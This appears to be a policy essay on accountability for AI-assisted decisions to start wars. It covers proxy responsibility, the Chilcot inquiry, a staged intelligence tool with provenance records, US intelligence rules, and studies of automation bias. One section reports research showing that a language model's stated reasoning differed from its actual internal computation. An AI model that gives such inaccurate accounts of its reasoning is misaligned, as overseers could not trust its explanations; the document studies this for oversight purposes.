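Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, wants governments to deal with the gap before anything goes wrong. Under proxy responsibility, a person takes responsibility for the decisions of a system that cannot bear it, much as a parent pays for a window their small child has broken. Sienknecht first set out the idea in *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), which calls any arrangement unethical if it allows lethal violence with nobody to blame for wrongdoing. *Proxy Responsibility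 for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025) then proposes dividing the decision process into compartments to clarify which institution is responsible for which part. Sienknecht now argues that an AI oversight body would create the conditions for assigning these responsibilities to individuals.

In the false-alarm case, one official might be responsible for the quality of the data and another for testing the model. An intelligence chief might be responsible for deciding that the model's forecast was fit to put before the cabinet. The head of government would still be responsible for going to war.

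Taking on such a duty does not mean accepting blame for whatever follows. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which Devitt uses, distinguishes role responsibility (whose duty it was to do something) from moral responsibility (who must answer for the harm). A proxy accepts a role beforehand, and whether they deserve blame afterwards depends on how well they performed that role.

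Holding proxies responsible is fair only if they know enough about the system. The US Defense Innovation Board, which proposed ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI, said that the United States would hold commanders responsible for their voluntary, intentional and informed use of it. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* points out that it is hard to say what counts as informed use. At a minimum, proxies would need to know what the tool was built to do, how often and in what kinds of case it had failed, what the developers had changed since the last test, and who was relying on its output. They would also need the power to withdraw it. Without that power, an official who learned during a crisis that the developers had updated the model overnight could not stop ministers from using it.

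Critics can object that this creates official scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt calls such people "cooked apples", meaning good personnel whose institution put them in an impossible position. She expects the public to punish them while the people who built and bought the system escape.

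Simpson gives the extreme example of a ship whose defences have to hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds and fire only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is formally in the loop but has no time to judge any of the targets. Simpson argues that holding the operator liable for a mistake would be exploitative, though it would suit a military that wanted to avoid institutional responsibility. A government could similarly blame a junior proxy for a disastrous war.

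Sienknecht concedes that a substitute is never as good as the original and that an institutional solution has its own risks. The scapegoat objection is decisive against any scheme that lets leaders transfer their own responsibility to an official, or that appoints people without the knowledge and power the job requires. It is much weaker if proxies willingly accept specific duties and leaders keep all of their own responsibility. Competent people might refuse to take responsibility for a tool said to forecast wars, but a cabinet would want to know about their refusal before relying on the tool.

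### Good advice that nobody can explain

Responsibility also becomes unclear when an AI tool's advice is good but nobody understands why. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentators treated it as the winning move. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects military planning systems to show it too, for instance by sending a tank where any trained officer would send infantry.

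Commanders cannot judge such a recommendation on its merits, because it contradicts the principles they would use to judge it. They can rely only on how reliable the system has been in general, which other people were responsible for establishing. Simpson concludes that if the advice turns out badly, the blame falls on the people and institutions that authorised and regulate the tool, not on commanders who used it as instructed. Commanders would also lose their claim to praise when the advice turns out well. Simpson thinks they would lose both blame and praise even for following ordinary advice that they might have thought of themselves.

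Simpson even argues that commanders would have a duty to follow a system known to do better than they do. A patient may choose a treatment that the doctor can explain over one with a better chance of recovery, but commanders have no such freedom, because other people would die as a result. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), Filler similarly argues that it can be wrong to refuse AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm. But Filler insists that leaders remain accountable for using force and carry a "moral remainder", a burden that stays with them even when the harm was justified.

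Simpson's argument is plausible for a well-tested tool in an ongoing war, though commanders would still have to check that the situation suited the tool, which is difficult when an enemy keeps changing tactics. The argument does not apply to the decision to start a war. Simpson's commanders receive their objective from above, while a cabinet has to choose one, and no tool has a record of good advice on going to war that could justify trusting it blindly. Responsibility that leaves the commanders also moves up to those who approved the system, and therefore towards the ministers in charge of them. A prime minister who followed a tool's unexplained advice into a war could not point to a higher authority that had told them to trust it.

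### Evidence in place of an explanation

If blame depended on explaining the model's output, nobody might ever be held to account. Sarah Logan, who studies international relations, thinks this requirement sets too high a standard of certainty. According to the ANU Coral Bell School's (2026) summary of her argument, an international court has already apportioned responsibility without absolute certainty and without the records a bureaucracy normally keeps.

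From 1993 to 2017, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide what had happened in a war where the perpetrators often left no usable paperwork. The judges relied on technologies they did not fully understand. Logan draws three practices from their work: corroboration, contestability and authentication.

Corroboration means checking one source against others. In the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, survivors described mass executions. Shell casings, the contents of mass graves and aerial photographs supported their accounts, so the judges did not have to rely on any single method. In the later trial of Vujadin Popović and others, the defence called its own experts to attack the prosecution's use of DNA to identify victims. The judges decided that this challenge had strengthened the evidence. Logan calls this openness to challenge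 contestability, and for AI she suggests having rival systems produce answers for people to compare.

Authentication means establishing that evidence comes from a source the court can trust. The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth at suspected graves but refused to let the court discuss how it had obtained them. The judges still admitted the images, treating them as documents that their American source had vouched for. For AI, Logan would pay particular attention to where the training data came from and who had handled it since.

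After a mistaken war, investigators could use these methods to ask what leaders knew, even if the investigators didn't know why the model's forecast was 70 percent. They could check whether other intelligence supported the forecast, whether anyone had challenged it, and whether the leaders had heard the challenge. Those facts bear directly on whether the leaders were negligent.

But the comparison has limits. Scientists cannot check forecasts of war against known samples, as they can with DNA matching. The tribunal used technology to help show what people had done, whereas an AI tool that shapes a decision about war is part of the events being examined. Logan recognises that the satellite images set a worrying precedent, because a party outside the court's control limited what the defence could challenge. An AI company could do the same by claiming trade secrets. Her approach also needs a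 body that can call witnesses and demand evidence, which international law seldom provides when a powerful state starts a war.

### What ordinary records made possible

National inquiries can have the power to examine the records behind a decision to go to war. Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war heard from 150 witnesses and analysed 150,000 documents, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). One was a note that Tony Blair, then prime minister, sent to President George W. Bush eight months before the invasion, without consulting government colleagues. In it he promised, "I will be with you, whatever". Papers like this allowed the inquiry to show who had committed Britain to what, and when.

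The report of the Iraq Inquiry (2016) traces Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq through letters, minutes and intelligence assessments, many of which it cites by author and date. By the end of January 2003, Blair had accepted an American timetable for military action by mid-March. The cabinet decided to join the invasion on 17 March, and parliament endorsed the decision the next day. According to the Institute for Government, the inquiry identified eleven decisions that a cabinet committee or a group of ministers should have taken together. That finding extends political responsibility beyond Blair to ministers who did not insist on being consulted and to the officials whose job was to involve them.

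The inquiry also compared the intelligence with the government's September 2002 dossier. IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report* quotes the inquiry's finding that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier's summary said that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's most senior intelligence assessments, judged that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, but the main text did not say that Iraq had continued to produce weapons. Because both the intelligence and the dossier survived, the inquiry could check the wording of each public claim against the intelligence behind it. If an AI model had written the assessment, investigators could make the same comparison, as long as officials had kept both its original output and the version they edited for ministers.

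These findings established political responsibility and gave critics much of what they needed for a moral case, but they did not settle the legal questions. The Chilcot inquiry did not say whether the invasion was lawful, and it did not find that Blair had knowingly misled parliament.

The written record was also incomplete. The *2016 Chilcot Iraq War Report Extracts*, a selection for civil servants, lists among the failures that nobody ensured decisions were properly recorded. The cabinet committee that should have examined the military options had last met on Iraq in March 1999. An AI tool that logged every step of its analysis would not have supplied the missing record of what ministers and officials had said to one another.

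## How a modular and transparent decision tool works, and where it falls short

Engineers can decide how much of the analysis behind a decision is recorded. A chatbot that answers "Will they attack?" in one step may record only the question and the answer. If engineers build the tool in separate stages, each stage can store what it received, what it produced and who checked the result.

Suppose the government wants to know whether the neighbour moving missile launchers towards the border will attack within two weeks. One possible design for the tool has seven stages: retrieval, translation, extraction, fusion, forecast, options and drafting.

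### From a search to a briefing

The retrieval stage searches the government's archives for documents that look relevant to the question and passes on a list of them. Many language-model tools already begin this way. The Next Wave (2025), a US government technology journal, describes the method, retrieval-augmented generation, as adding information from one or more data stores to a model's output. To test this stage, analysts can hide documents they know to be relevant among thousands of others and count how many the stage finds. The hidden documents should include some that point to a peaceful explanation, such as a calendar of military exercises, because later stages cannot weigh a document that retrieval missed. If officials switch the stage off, analysts search by hand.

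The translation stage turns foreign speech and text into the analysts' language. Linguists can test it by translating a sample themselves before they see the software's version, paying most attention to military slang. When this stage is off, linguists do all the translating and the work slows down.

The extraction stage turns the translated text and any photographs into separate claims, such as that six launchers were on a named road at 4.10 on Tuesday morning. Testers compare these claims with those people drew from the same material, and count how many the software missed and how many it invented. When extraction is switched off, analysts enter the claims in the same format, so the later stages still work.

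The fusion stage combines these claims into one account of where they agree, where they conflict and which share an origin. Testers can give it contradictory reports and several reworded copies of a single report, and it should keep the contradiction and count the copies as one report. Without this stage, analysts get a list of claims to combine themselves.

The forecast stage uses the combined account and figures on how often similar situations led to an attack to estimate the probability of an attack within a stated period. It is the hardest stage to test. Replaying old crises with the outcomes hidden is unreliable if the language model was trained on recent text, because that text includes events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a correct answer may only be recall. Developers can test the stage on new events that are more common than wars, such as mobilisations and border clashes.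 If its probabilities are accurate, about seven in ten of the events it rates at 70 percent should happen. With forecasting off, the briefing contains the facts but no probability, and analysts have to give their own judgement.

The options stage takes the account, the forecast, and the government's aims and legal limits, and lists possible actions with their likely drawbacks. Planners can test it on invented crises for which they have already written their own lists, to see whether it leaves out diplomacy or doing nothing. If it is switched off, staff write the options as they do now.

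The drafting stage turns the results people have approved into a briefing and links each sentence to the claims behind it. Reviewers check that every sentence follows from its claims and that "possibly" has not become "probably". If this stage is turned off, an analyst writes the briefing.

An off switch is useful only if someone can take over the work. For example, a ministry that has dismissed its linguists cannot realistically switch off its AI translation tool during a crisis.

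### The record each stage leaves

Each stage should add an entry to the provenance record giving its source, the model and version, the prompt (the instruction the model received), the confidence of the result and the person who reviewed it. For one intercepted radio message, an invented record might look like this:

| Stage | Source | Model and version | Prompt or setting | Confidence | Human reviewer |
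|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Signals archive and allied reports | Search model 4.1 | Launcher movements near the border since 20 April | 212 documents found, 9 relevant | Duty analyst |
| Translation | Intercept 0417, with original audio | Translation model 2.3 | Use military vocabulary | 0.81; could also mean "training positions" | Linguist |
| Extraction | Intercept 0417, lines 3 to 5 | Extraction model 1.7 | List unit, place, time and action | 0.93 | None |
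| Fusion | Intercept 0417; allied summary 88, which cites intercept 0417 | Fusion model 3.0 | Group reports by origin | One origin | Senior analyst |
| Forecast | Combined account 12; starting chance of 1 percent | Forecast model 5.2 | Chance of attack within 14 days | 15 percent | Senior analyst |
| Options | Combined account 12; forecast 31; aims from the foreign ministry | Planning model 2.0 | Include options without force | 11 options found, 4 dropped | Planning staff |
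| Drafting | All items above | Language model 6.1 | One page; keep every doubt | All sentences linked to a claim | Analyst, who made two changes |

The version number matters because the same prompt may produce a different answer after developers update the model. "None" in the extraction row is also useful because it shows that nobody checked that step. The CIA report that Semafor described as the first written without human involvement would presumably have had "None" in every row.

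The confidence figures measure different things. The translation model's 0.81 is a score for its choice of words, and the forecast's 15 percent is the chance of an attack, so multiplying them would make no sense. A score also means very little unless testers have checked how often the model is right when it gives that score.

### One model instead of seven

A general-purpose model can now do all of this work from a single prompt, and it might do some of it better because it can use more context. For example, if a unit held an exercise last May, a general model given the whole archive could use that fact to choose between "firing positions" and "training positions" when translating the unit's radio message, while a separate translation stage would receive only the message. A modular tool also loses information whenever one stage passes on a summary instead of the original.

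Errors also add up across stages, as they do across the groups of people who build and run a tool. If each of seven stages has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious error, only about 70 percent of briefings would be free of serious errors. If people check every stage and catch four errors out of five, the figure rises to about 93 percent. Most of the benefit of a staged design comes from checking between stages, and a government that skips the checks might do better with one good model.

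With a single model, though, officials may be able to check only the finished briefing, where a mistranslated word is very hard to find. They also can't reliably keep its translations while switching off its forecasts, because even if they instruct it not to forecast, implicit forecasts may still affect which facts it selects. A government could find out which design makes fewer mistakes by running both on the same material, but the staged tool clearly makes it easier for people to find and correct them.

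A ministry can also combine the two designs by calling the same general model seven times, each time with a different prompt, and saving every result. This creates a record and lets people intervene between stages, but every stage has the same weaknesses.

Commercial products already combine several models. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that brings together data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking systems and social media. Vision models follow vehicles and buildings, while language software searches text. According to Palantir, users can set rules that trigger alerts and ask the system questions in plain English. Such a product is modular for the government that buys it only if the government can test one model separately, see what that model passed on and replace it with another company's.

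### What people mean by transparency

A minister who asks for a transparent tool might want to see the sources behind a briefing. A single model can link its statements to documents, but a modular tool's separate stages make the links easier to check. Each claim has a fixed place in the record, which the drafting stage can be made to cite.

The minister might instead want to know which program or person produced a particular step. Modularity provides this information most directly. If the briefing says that the launchers are going to firing positions, the minister can use the record to trace that claim to one translation model and one linguist.

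Understanding why a component produced its output is much harder. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) describes attempts to explain opaque models with simpler ones that imitate their answers. The simpler models are approximations, and some scholars say they offer "ersatz understanding". Modularity helps only a little, because rerunning the forecast stage without the intercept can show that the result depended on that message, but not why the model gave it so much weight.

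People disagree about how much of this understanding a user needs. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". He wanted to follow the critical parts of the process without knowing what every artificial neuron was doing. Nathan Wood, lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, has argued that commanders mainly need to know when a system will work and when it will fail, and that explanations could make them too trusting. Knowing when a system will fail is a reasonable standard for software that recognises tanks, because testers can try it on thousands of photographs. The standard is much harder to meet for forecasts of war, because there is no comparable record to test them against.

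The US National Academies, in work that Marijan draws on, distinguish a real-time display of what a system is doing from a later explanation of its reasoning. A leader needs the display during a crisis, and investigators need the explanation afterwards. The same record can serve both only if someone designs a short version for the leader.

Transparency can also mean disclosure to outsiders, such as a parliament, an ally or an adversary. Marijan finds militaries far more willing to make systems understandable to their own staff than to let outsiders evaluate them, partly because details could help an enemy corrupt the data. Modularity could make disclosure easier, since inspectors could examine the forecast model's test results without seeing the secret reports that went into it, but a government could still choose not to disclose anything.

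### When two reports are really one

The 15 percent in the invented record comes from a short calculation. Suppose the chance of a real threat is 1 percent before any report arrives. Reports like the intercept appear in 90 percent of cases when there is a threat and in 5 percent when there is none. Out of 10,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real threat, and 90 of those would produce a report. The other 9,900 would produce 495 false alarms. A government that has received one report is therefore in one of 585 situations, of which 90 are real:

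90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent

Now a second report arrives. If it is independent, it would appear in 81 of the 90 real cases and in about 25 of the 495 false alarms:

81 ÷ (81 + 24.75) ≈ 77 percent

Each independent report multiplies the odds of a threat by 18, which is 90 percent divided by 5 percent. The first report raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, and the second raises them to 324:99.

But the second report may be an ally's summary of the same intercept. The ally would have written it whether the intercept was right or wrong, so it adds no evidence, and the chance of a threat stays at 15 percent. A cabinet that mistook the summary for confirmation would think a threat more likely than not.

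Analysts may not spot the overlap from the texts alone, since the summary could be in another language, carry a later date and come from a different agency. A provenance record shows it because both entries trace back to intercept 0417. Without a record, analysts would have to suspect the connection and ask. If they thought the second report was equally likely to be a copy or independent, the chance of a threat would be only about 25 percent, well below the midpoint between 15 and 77.

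Governments have made this kind of mistake. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that several sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim rested mainly on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying.

Independent sources can also become dependent inside the tool. Suppose two spies who have never met each send a message, and the same translation model misreads a military term that both use. If that misreading alone causes false alarms in 4 percent of cases without a threat, both messages will be wrong in about 4 percent of those cases, compared with 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. Two reports would then raise the chance of a threat to only about 17 percent. The record would show that the same version of the same model translated both messages, which would give an analyst a reason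 to have a linguist or a different model retranslate one. Using a second model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because companies often train their models on much of the same text.

### Sound parts, bad results

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) examine an imagined staged tool from a safety engineering perspective. One set of models checks sensor data for departures from peacetime behaviour, and another looks for unusual items in intelligence, news and diplomatic papers. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a third set of models that recommends how to use force. Assaad and Williams identify three kinds of complexity that could make such a system dangerous.

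Interactive and nonlinear complexity comes from the connections between parts. An error in one part can spread to others, and its effects may appear far from the cause. In one example, developers trained the model of the enemy's movements on civilian data from peacetime. The model might pass every peacetime test and then misjudge where the enemy's forces are during a crisis, when those forces stop behaving normally. The planning models would use those wrong positions and could overestimate the chance that an attack would succeed.

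Another, less obvious flaw in the design is that the planning models start from the threat analysis, so their recommendations will tend to fit it. A leader who sees the two side by side may think the plan confirms the threat, just as a copied report can seem to confirm the original, although the plan and the analysis rest on the same judgement.

Software complexity mostly means opacity. Assaad and Williams expect opacity to lead users to trust a system too much or too little, especially under stress. They add that a system's purpose and capabilities limit how unpredictable it can be. This favours narrow stages, because a translation model can mistranslate an order but cannot recommend a blockade. A general model that does everything can go wrong in many more ways.

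Dynamic complexity comes from the speed and scale at which AI systems and their data change. Data also arrive with different delays, so a threat analysis may combine several moments as if they were one. Suppose a satellite photographs launchers in firing positions at 6 a.m., the launchers withdraw at 9, and at noon an intercept mentions that their crews are awake and ready. Even if each stage processed its material correctly, the briefing would still describe armed launchers at the border with crews standing by. To catch this error, each entry in the record needs the time of the observation as well as the time when the software processed it.

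Assaad and Williams recommend a formal safety review before a government adopts such a tool, with a list of changes that would trigger another review. They have not tested their imagined system, so they cannot say how often these failures would happen. Their argument shows that, even after seven good test results, testers still have to run the whole chain on invented crises, with late data and with some stages switched off.

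### An explanation that may be wrong

A stage can have clearly defined inputs and outputs and still be opaque inside. To address this, Müller and colleagues suggest asking the model for detailed justifications with facts that people can verify, but they warn that language models have sometimes given reasons that differed from those they actually used. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a simple case in which a model, asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying the one, as taught in school. When researchers examined its internal calculations, they found that it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

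The model's sum was correct, and anyone could check it. The same gap between stated and actual reasons is more serious in a forecast of war. A model's written explanation might attribute a higher chance of attack to the launchers when the increase came mainly from hostile language in the newspapers. The explanation would look sensible to the cabinet, which would have no right answer to compare it with.

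Müller and colleagues want integrators to compare the model's stated reasons with its internal reasoning. A company may refuse the access this requires, and current research methods can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model. Analysts can run a cruder test themselves by removing a factor from the input and checking whether the forecast changes. If the model's explanation lists the launchers as decisive but the forecast hardly changes without them, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. A provenance record should therefore store a model's written reasoning as an output to check, not as the cause of the result.

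### The people who connect the tool

Integrators choose which archives the retrieval stage searches, what level of risk triggers an alert and what appears on the minister's screen. They connect an AI system built by developers to the organisation that uses it, and they need to understand both. Müller and colleagues point out that developers often know little about politics or military affairs, and that the leaders and officials who use the system often have little technical training.

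The job is harder with a model bought off the shelf. Müller and colleagues say such models come with practically no documentation from their developers, so integrators have to work out and document how the model behaves themselves. They can adjust it with extra training, known as fine-tuning, but they cannot rebuild it. They also have to watch for updates to the underlying model, which could disrupt everything connected to it.

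Müller and colleagues illustrate the danger of having no integrator with an episode from March 2025. Senior US officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss a planned strike in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist, because a phone's automatic contact suggestion had earlier saved the journalist's number under someone else's name. Nobody broke the encryption. The officials had combined ordinary products for a purpose that nobody had checked, and an integrator would probably have stopped them.

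Integrators make mistakes of their own. They might connect the fusion stage to an old version of the translation model, or leave the confidence figures off the screen to make it tidier. They can also build a tool so cumbersome that a minister goes back to a public chatbot. When the US military tried a planning tool in 2003, its users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible method the developers provided. Users would probably also avoid a provenance record that takes twenty clicks to open.

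Testing the tool with its real users is difficult because there are few of them, and they change when governments do. Users such as ministers can also overrule an integrator or dismiss an outside contractor, which gives integrators a reason to keep quiet about a fault. Müller and colleagues observe that people usually blame the design or the user after a failure and overlook the integrators between them. The provenance record could correct this by showing which integrators connected each source, who set the alert level and when they last changed it.

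### What existing rules require

The United States publishes some of its rules on intelligence sourcing, and parts of them resemble a provenance record. Its general standard for analysis requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and identify which sources support which judgements, as SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* explains. SC Media worries about AI-written assessments that have the usual headings and careful phrases but do not show which source supports which sentence. Such assessments also have no author to question. A US Air Force intelligence unit has asked researchers how to verify that a language model meets the standard (Air University, *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*).

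The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, covers citation in a separate 2015 directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It calls for analysts to use numbered endnotes and cite the most original usable source. Analysts who followed it would cite the intercept behind the ally's summary. The directive also encourages a short statement on which sources genuinely corroborate one another, which a cabinet would need to know about the launchers, but it does not require this statement or mention AI.

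ODNI filled part of that gap in December 2024 with a standard on citing public and commercial information. Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard that analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. It compares this to describing a human source, where a model's training data correspond to the informant's access and its accuracy rate to the informant's reliability. If a company has repackaged someone else's data, the citation should also name the original owner and describe any changes, which helps readers notice when two commercial services are selling the same information.

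Federal News Network reports that the standard covers both generative AI and models that classify data. Babel Street, a company that sells intelligence software, reproduces an example citation that includes the user's prompt. The standard is therefore close to the record in the table, at least for open sources. It is much less clear that the standard applies to a model that translates a secret intercept or forecasts an attack from secret reports.

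A broader directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed in January 2025. Agencies must list their models in a central registry, audit them periodically and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. They must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Staff must be able to challenge and reject AI findings, and they remain accountable for their analysis. The directive uses "AI provenance" to mean the history of the model itself, so provenance does not guarantee a step-by-step record for each briefing. The directive also does not require separate stages.

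Most of the directive does not apply to AI that is free to the public, that the agency has not modified and that staff use on public terms, although its rules on managing risk still apply. This exemption covers the kind of public tool that Müller and colleagues expect impatient users to turn to. The directive's future is also uncertain, since ODNI's *Policies* lists the agencies' policies as under review for compliance with executive direction.

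Rules on modular design come mainly from defence procurement. Since 2019, US law has required major defence programmes to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable, so that the military can replace one company's component with another's. This could help a government replace a translation model. But the law governs how components connect, and a forecast could pass through standard connections without its sources. NATO's principles for military AI include traceability and explainability, but they do not specify what a record must contain.

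Michael Ellis of the CIA has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The article argues that agencies need to redesign their present standards, which they built for human work. One unsettled question is how to separate a machine's synthesis from an analyst's judgement. A staged tool would make this easier by giving each its own entry.

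### Secrecy and haste

Even a complete record may not reach the people who need it. When operations, security or the protection of sources requires it, ODNI lets agencies withhold the notice that AI shaped a piece of data. Under its sourcing directive, analysts must remove sourcing information before a product goes to the public. Parliaments and citizens could therefore see a forecast of an attack without learning that it rested on one intercept.

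Secrecy inside governments can cause double counting as well. Two agencies that hide their informants' identities from each other may not realise that they are relying on the same person. A permanent code for each informant would let analysts see the overlap without learning the name. ODNI already lets analysts keep an unclassified document number in a report after removing more sensitive details, but two documents based on one informant would have two numbers. Informant codes would carry a risk, because an enemy who obtained several reports with the same code could work out who had known everything in them.

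In a crisis there may be no time to prepare or read the record. ODNI's sourcing directive lets analysts issue an urgent product without full sourcing and supply the rest as soon as feasible, within 30 days at most. That rule is sensible for an unexpected attack, but a cabinet could decide to go to war based on the product and receive the remaining sourcing only after fighting had begun. A staged tool could avoid much of this delay by creating the record's entries automatically.

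A modular tool could also record more entries than a minister will read in an hour. A briefing based on 300 documents might have 900 entries from retrieval, translation and extraction alone. Marijan cites researchers who argue that making a system visible achieves little unless people have the motivation and skill to oversee it. The first page of a briefing could instead show how many independent origins support its main claim and which stages nobody reviewed, leaving the full record for analysts.

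The reviewer's name can also become a formality. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that rules meant to make analysis rigorous can become "performative", and people were formally in charge during the Chinese ship incident. To test whether its reviewers are really checking, a ministry can plant known errors during exercises, such as a mistranslated order or a copied report, and count how many the reviewers catch before the briefing is finished.

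## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Researchers test how people use machine advice by planting errors in it and counting how many people catch them. They also have to give good advice and count how often people ignore it, because ignoring good advice can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the US crew that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 was under extreme stress and rejected the output of its ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

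### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

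For comparison, the researchers used 702 people who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They chose people who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Two of the researchers had already found in the full survey that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did, on both sets of figures in the paper. The summary tables give rates of 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, while the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The paper does not explain the difference.

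To measure automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier trials, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, and the public did so in 9 percent. But those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, when this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

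Training may explain the gap, though the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored well above the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet. The cadets also differed from the public in that they attended an American military academy, took the test three years later and earned a small amount of course credit for it. They were also better at the task, identifying 77 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52 percent, little better than the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

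Cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4 percent and 45.1 percent of trials respectively. The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. The figures may not support this, because they seem to include people who had nothing to change, since their first answer already matched the correct advice. The number of trials is about what one would get by counting every easier round with AI advice.

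Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been "extensively" tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in training, while the public made almost no distinction. It hardly mattered to the cadets whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment, what participants were told about testing had no connection with whether the advice was right. The result suggests that future officers would pay attention to a tool's test record, which helps only if the tests resemble the situation they are in.

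The experiment also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. It could not show how often people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. A government could make that mistake if its forecasting tool missed the preparations for an attack.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets are many years away from advising a president. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. In October 2023 each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled technology and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The scenarios varied nine features at random, which let Lushenko estimate the effect of each one separately. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, the main effects were:

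| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | Lowest number | −31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a person | −9 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +9 |
| Use for collecting intelligence | Use for strikes | +7 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +5 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, equal to about one and a quarter steps on the original scale. Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. US regulation raised trust about as much as international regulation. Whether China, Russia or an American ally also used the technology made no clear difference.

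Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about trust in a war-room adviser. The scenarios described US Army forces using the technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and none described a tool that advises leaders on whether to start a war. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes the same survey as a study of partnership with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko thinks the attitudes probably carry over to strategy and suggests that colleagues who doubt this repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

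The officers also knew from each scenario how many people would die, whereas a cabinet would have to decide how far to trust a forecast before learning the outcome. The sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses from officers who were available and willing, and the study measured their stated answers rather than their behavior. None of the nine features was an explanation or a record of sources, so the study did not test whether transparency would have changed anyone's mind.

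Younger military personnel may be less cautious. Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets at universities across the United States. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept false positives if the technology contributed to the mission.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

People who have ten seconds to identify an aircraft have little time to reason. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles in which reasoning helps. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

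Researchers at the Wharton business school ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Those with access to AI could consult a ChatGPT assistant built into the survey as much or as little as they wished. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0 percent when its answers were right and 31.5 percent when its answers were wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong ones 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to help them reason.

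The 80 percent figure overstates how far the assistant changed people's minds. Many people would have given the same wrong answers without it, and people who already knew the solution had less reason to ask. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly chose who had the assistant and when it would be wrong. If its errors affected only the people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by roughly 27 percentage points.

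Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A minister's confidence after using such a tool would therefore be poor evidence that the tool was right.

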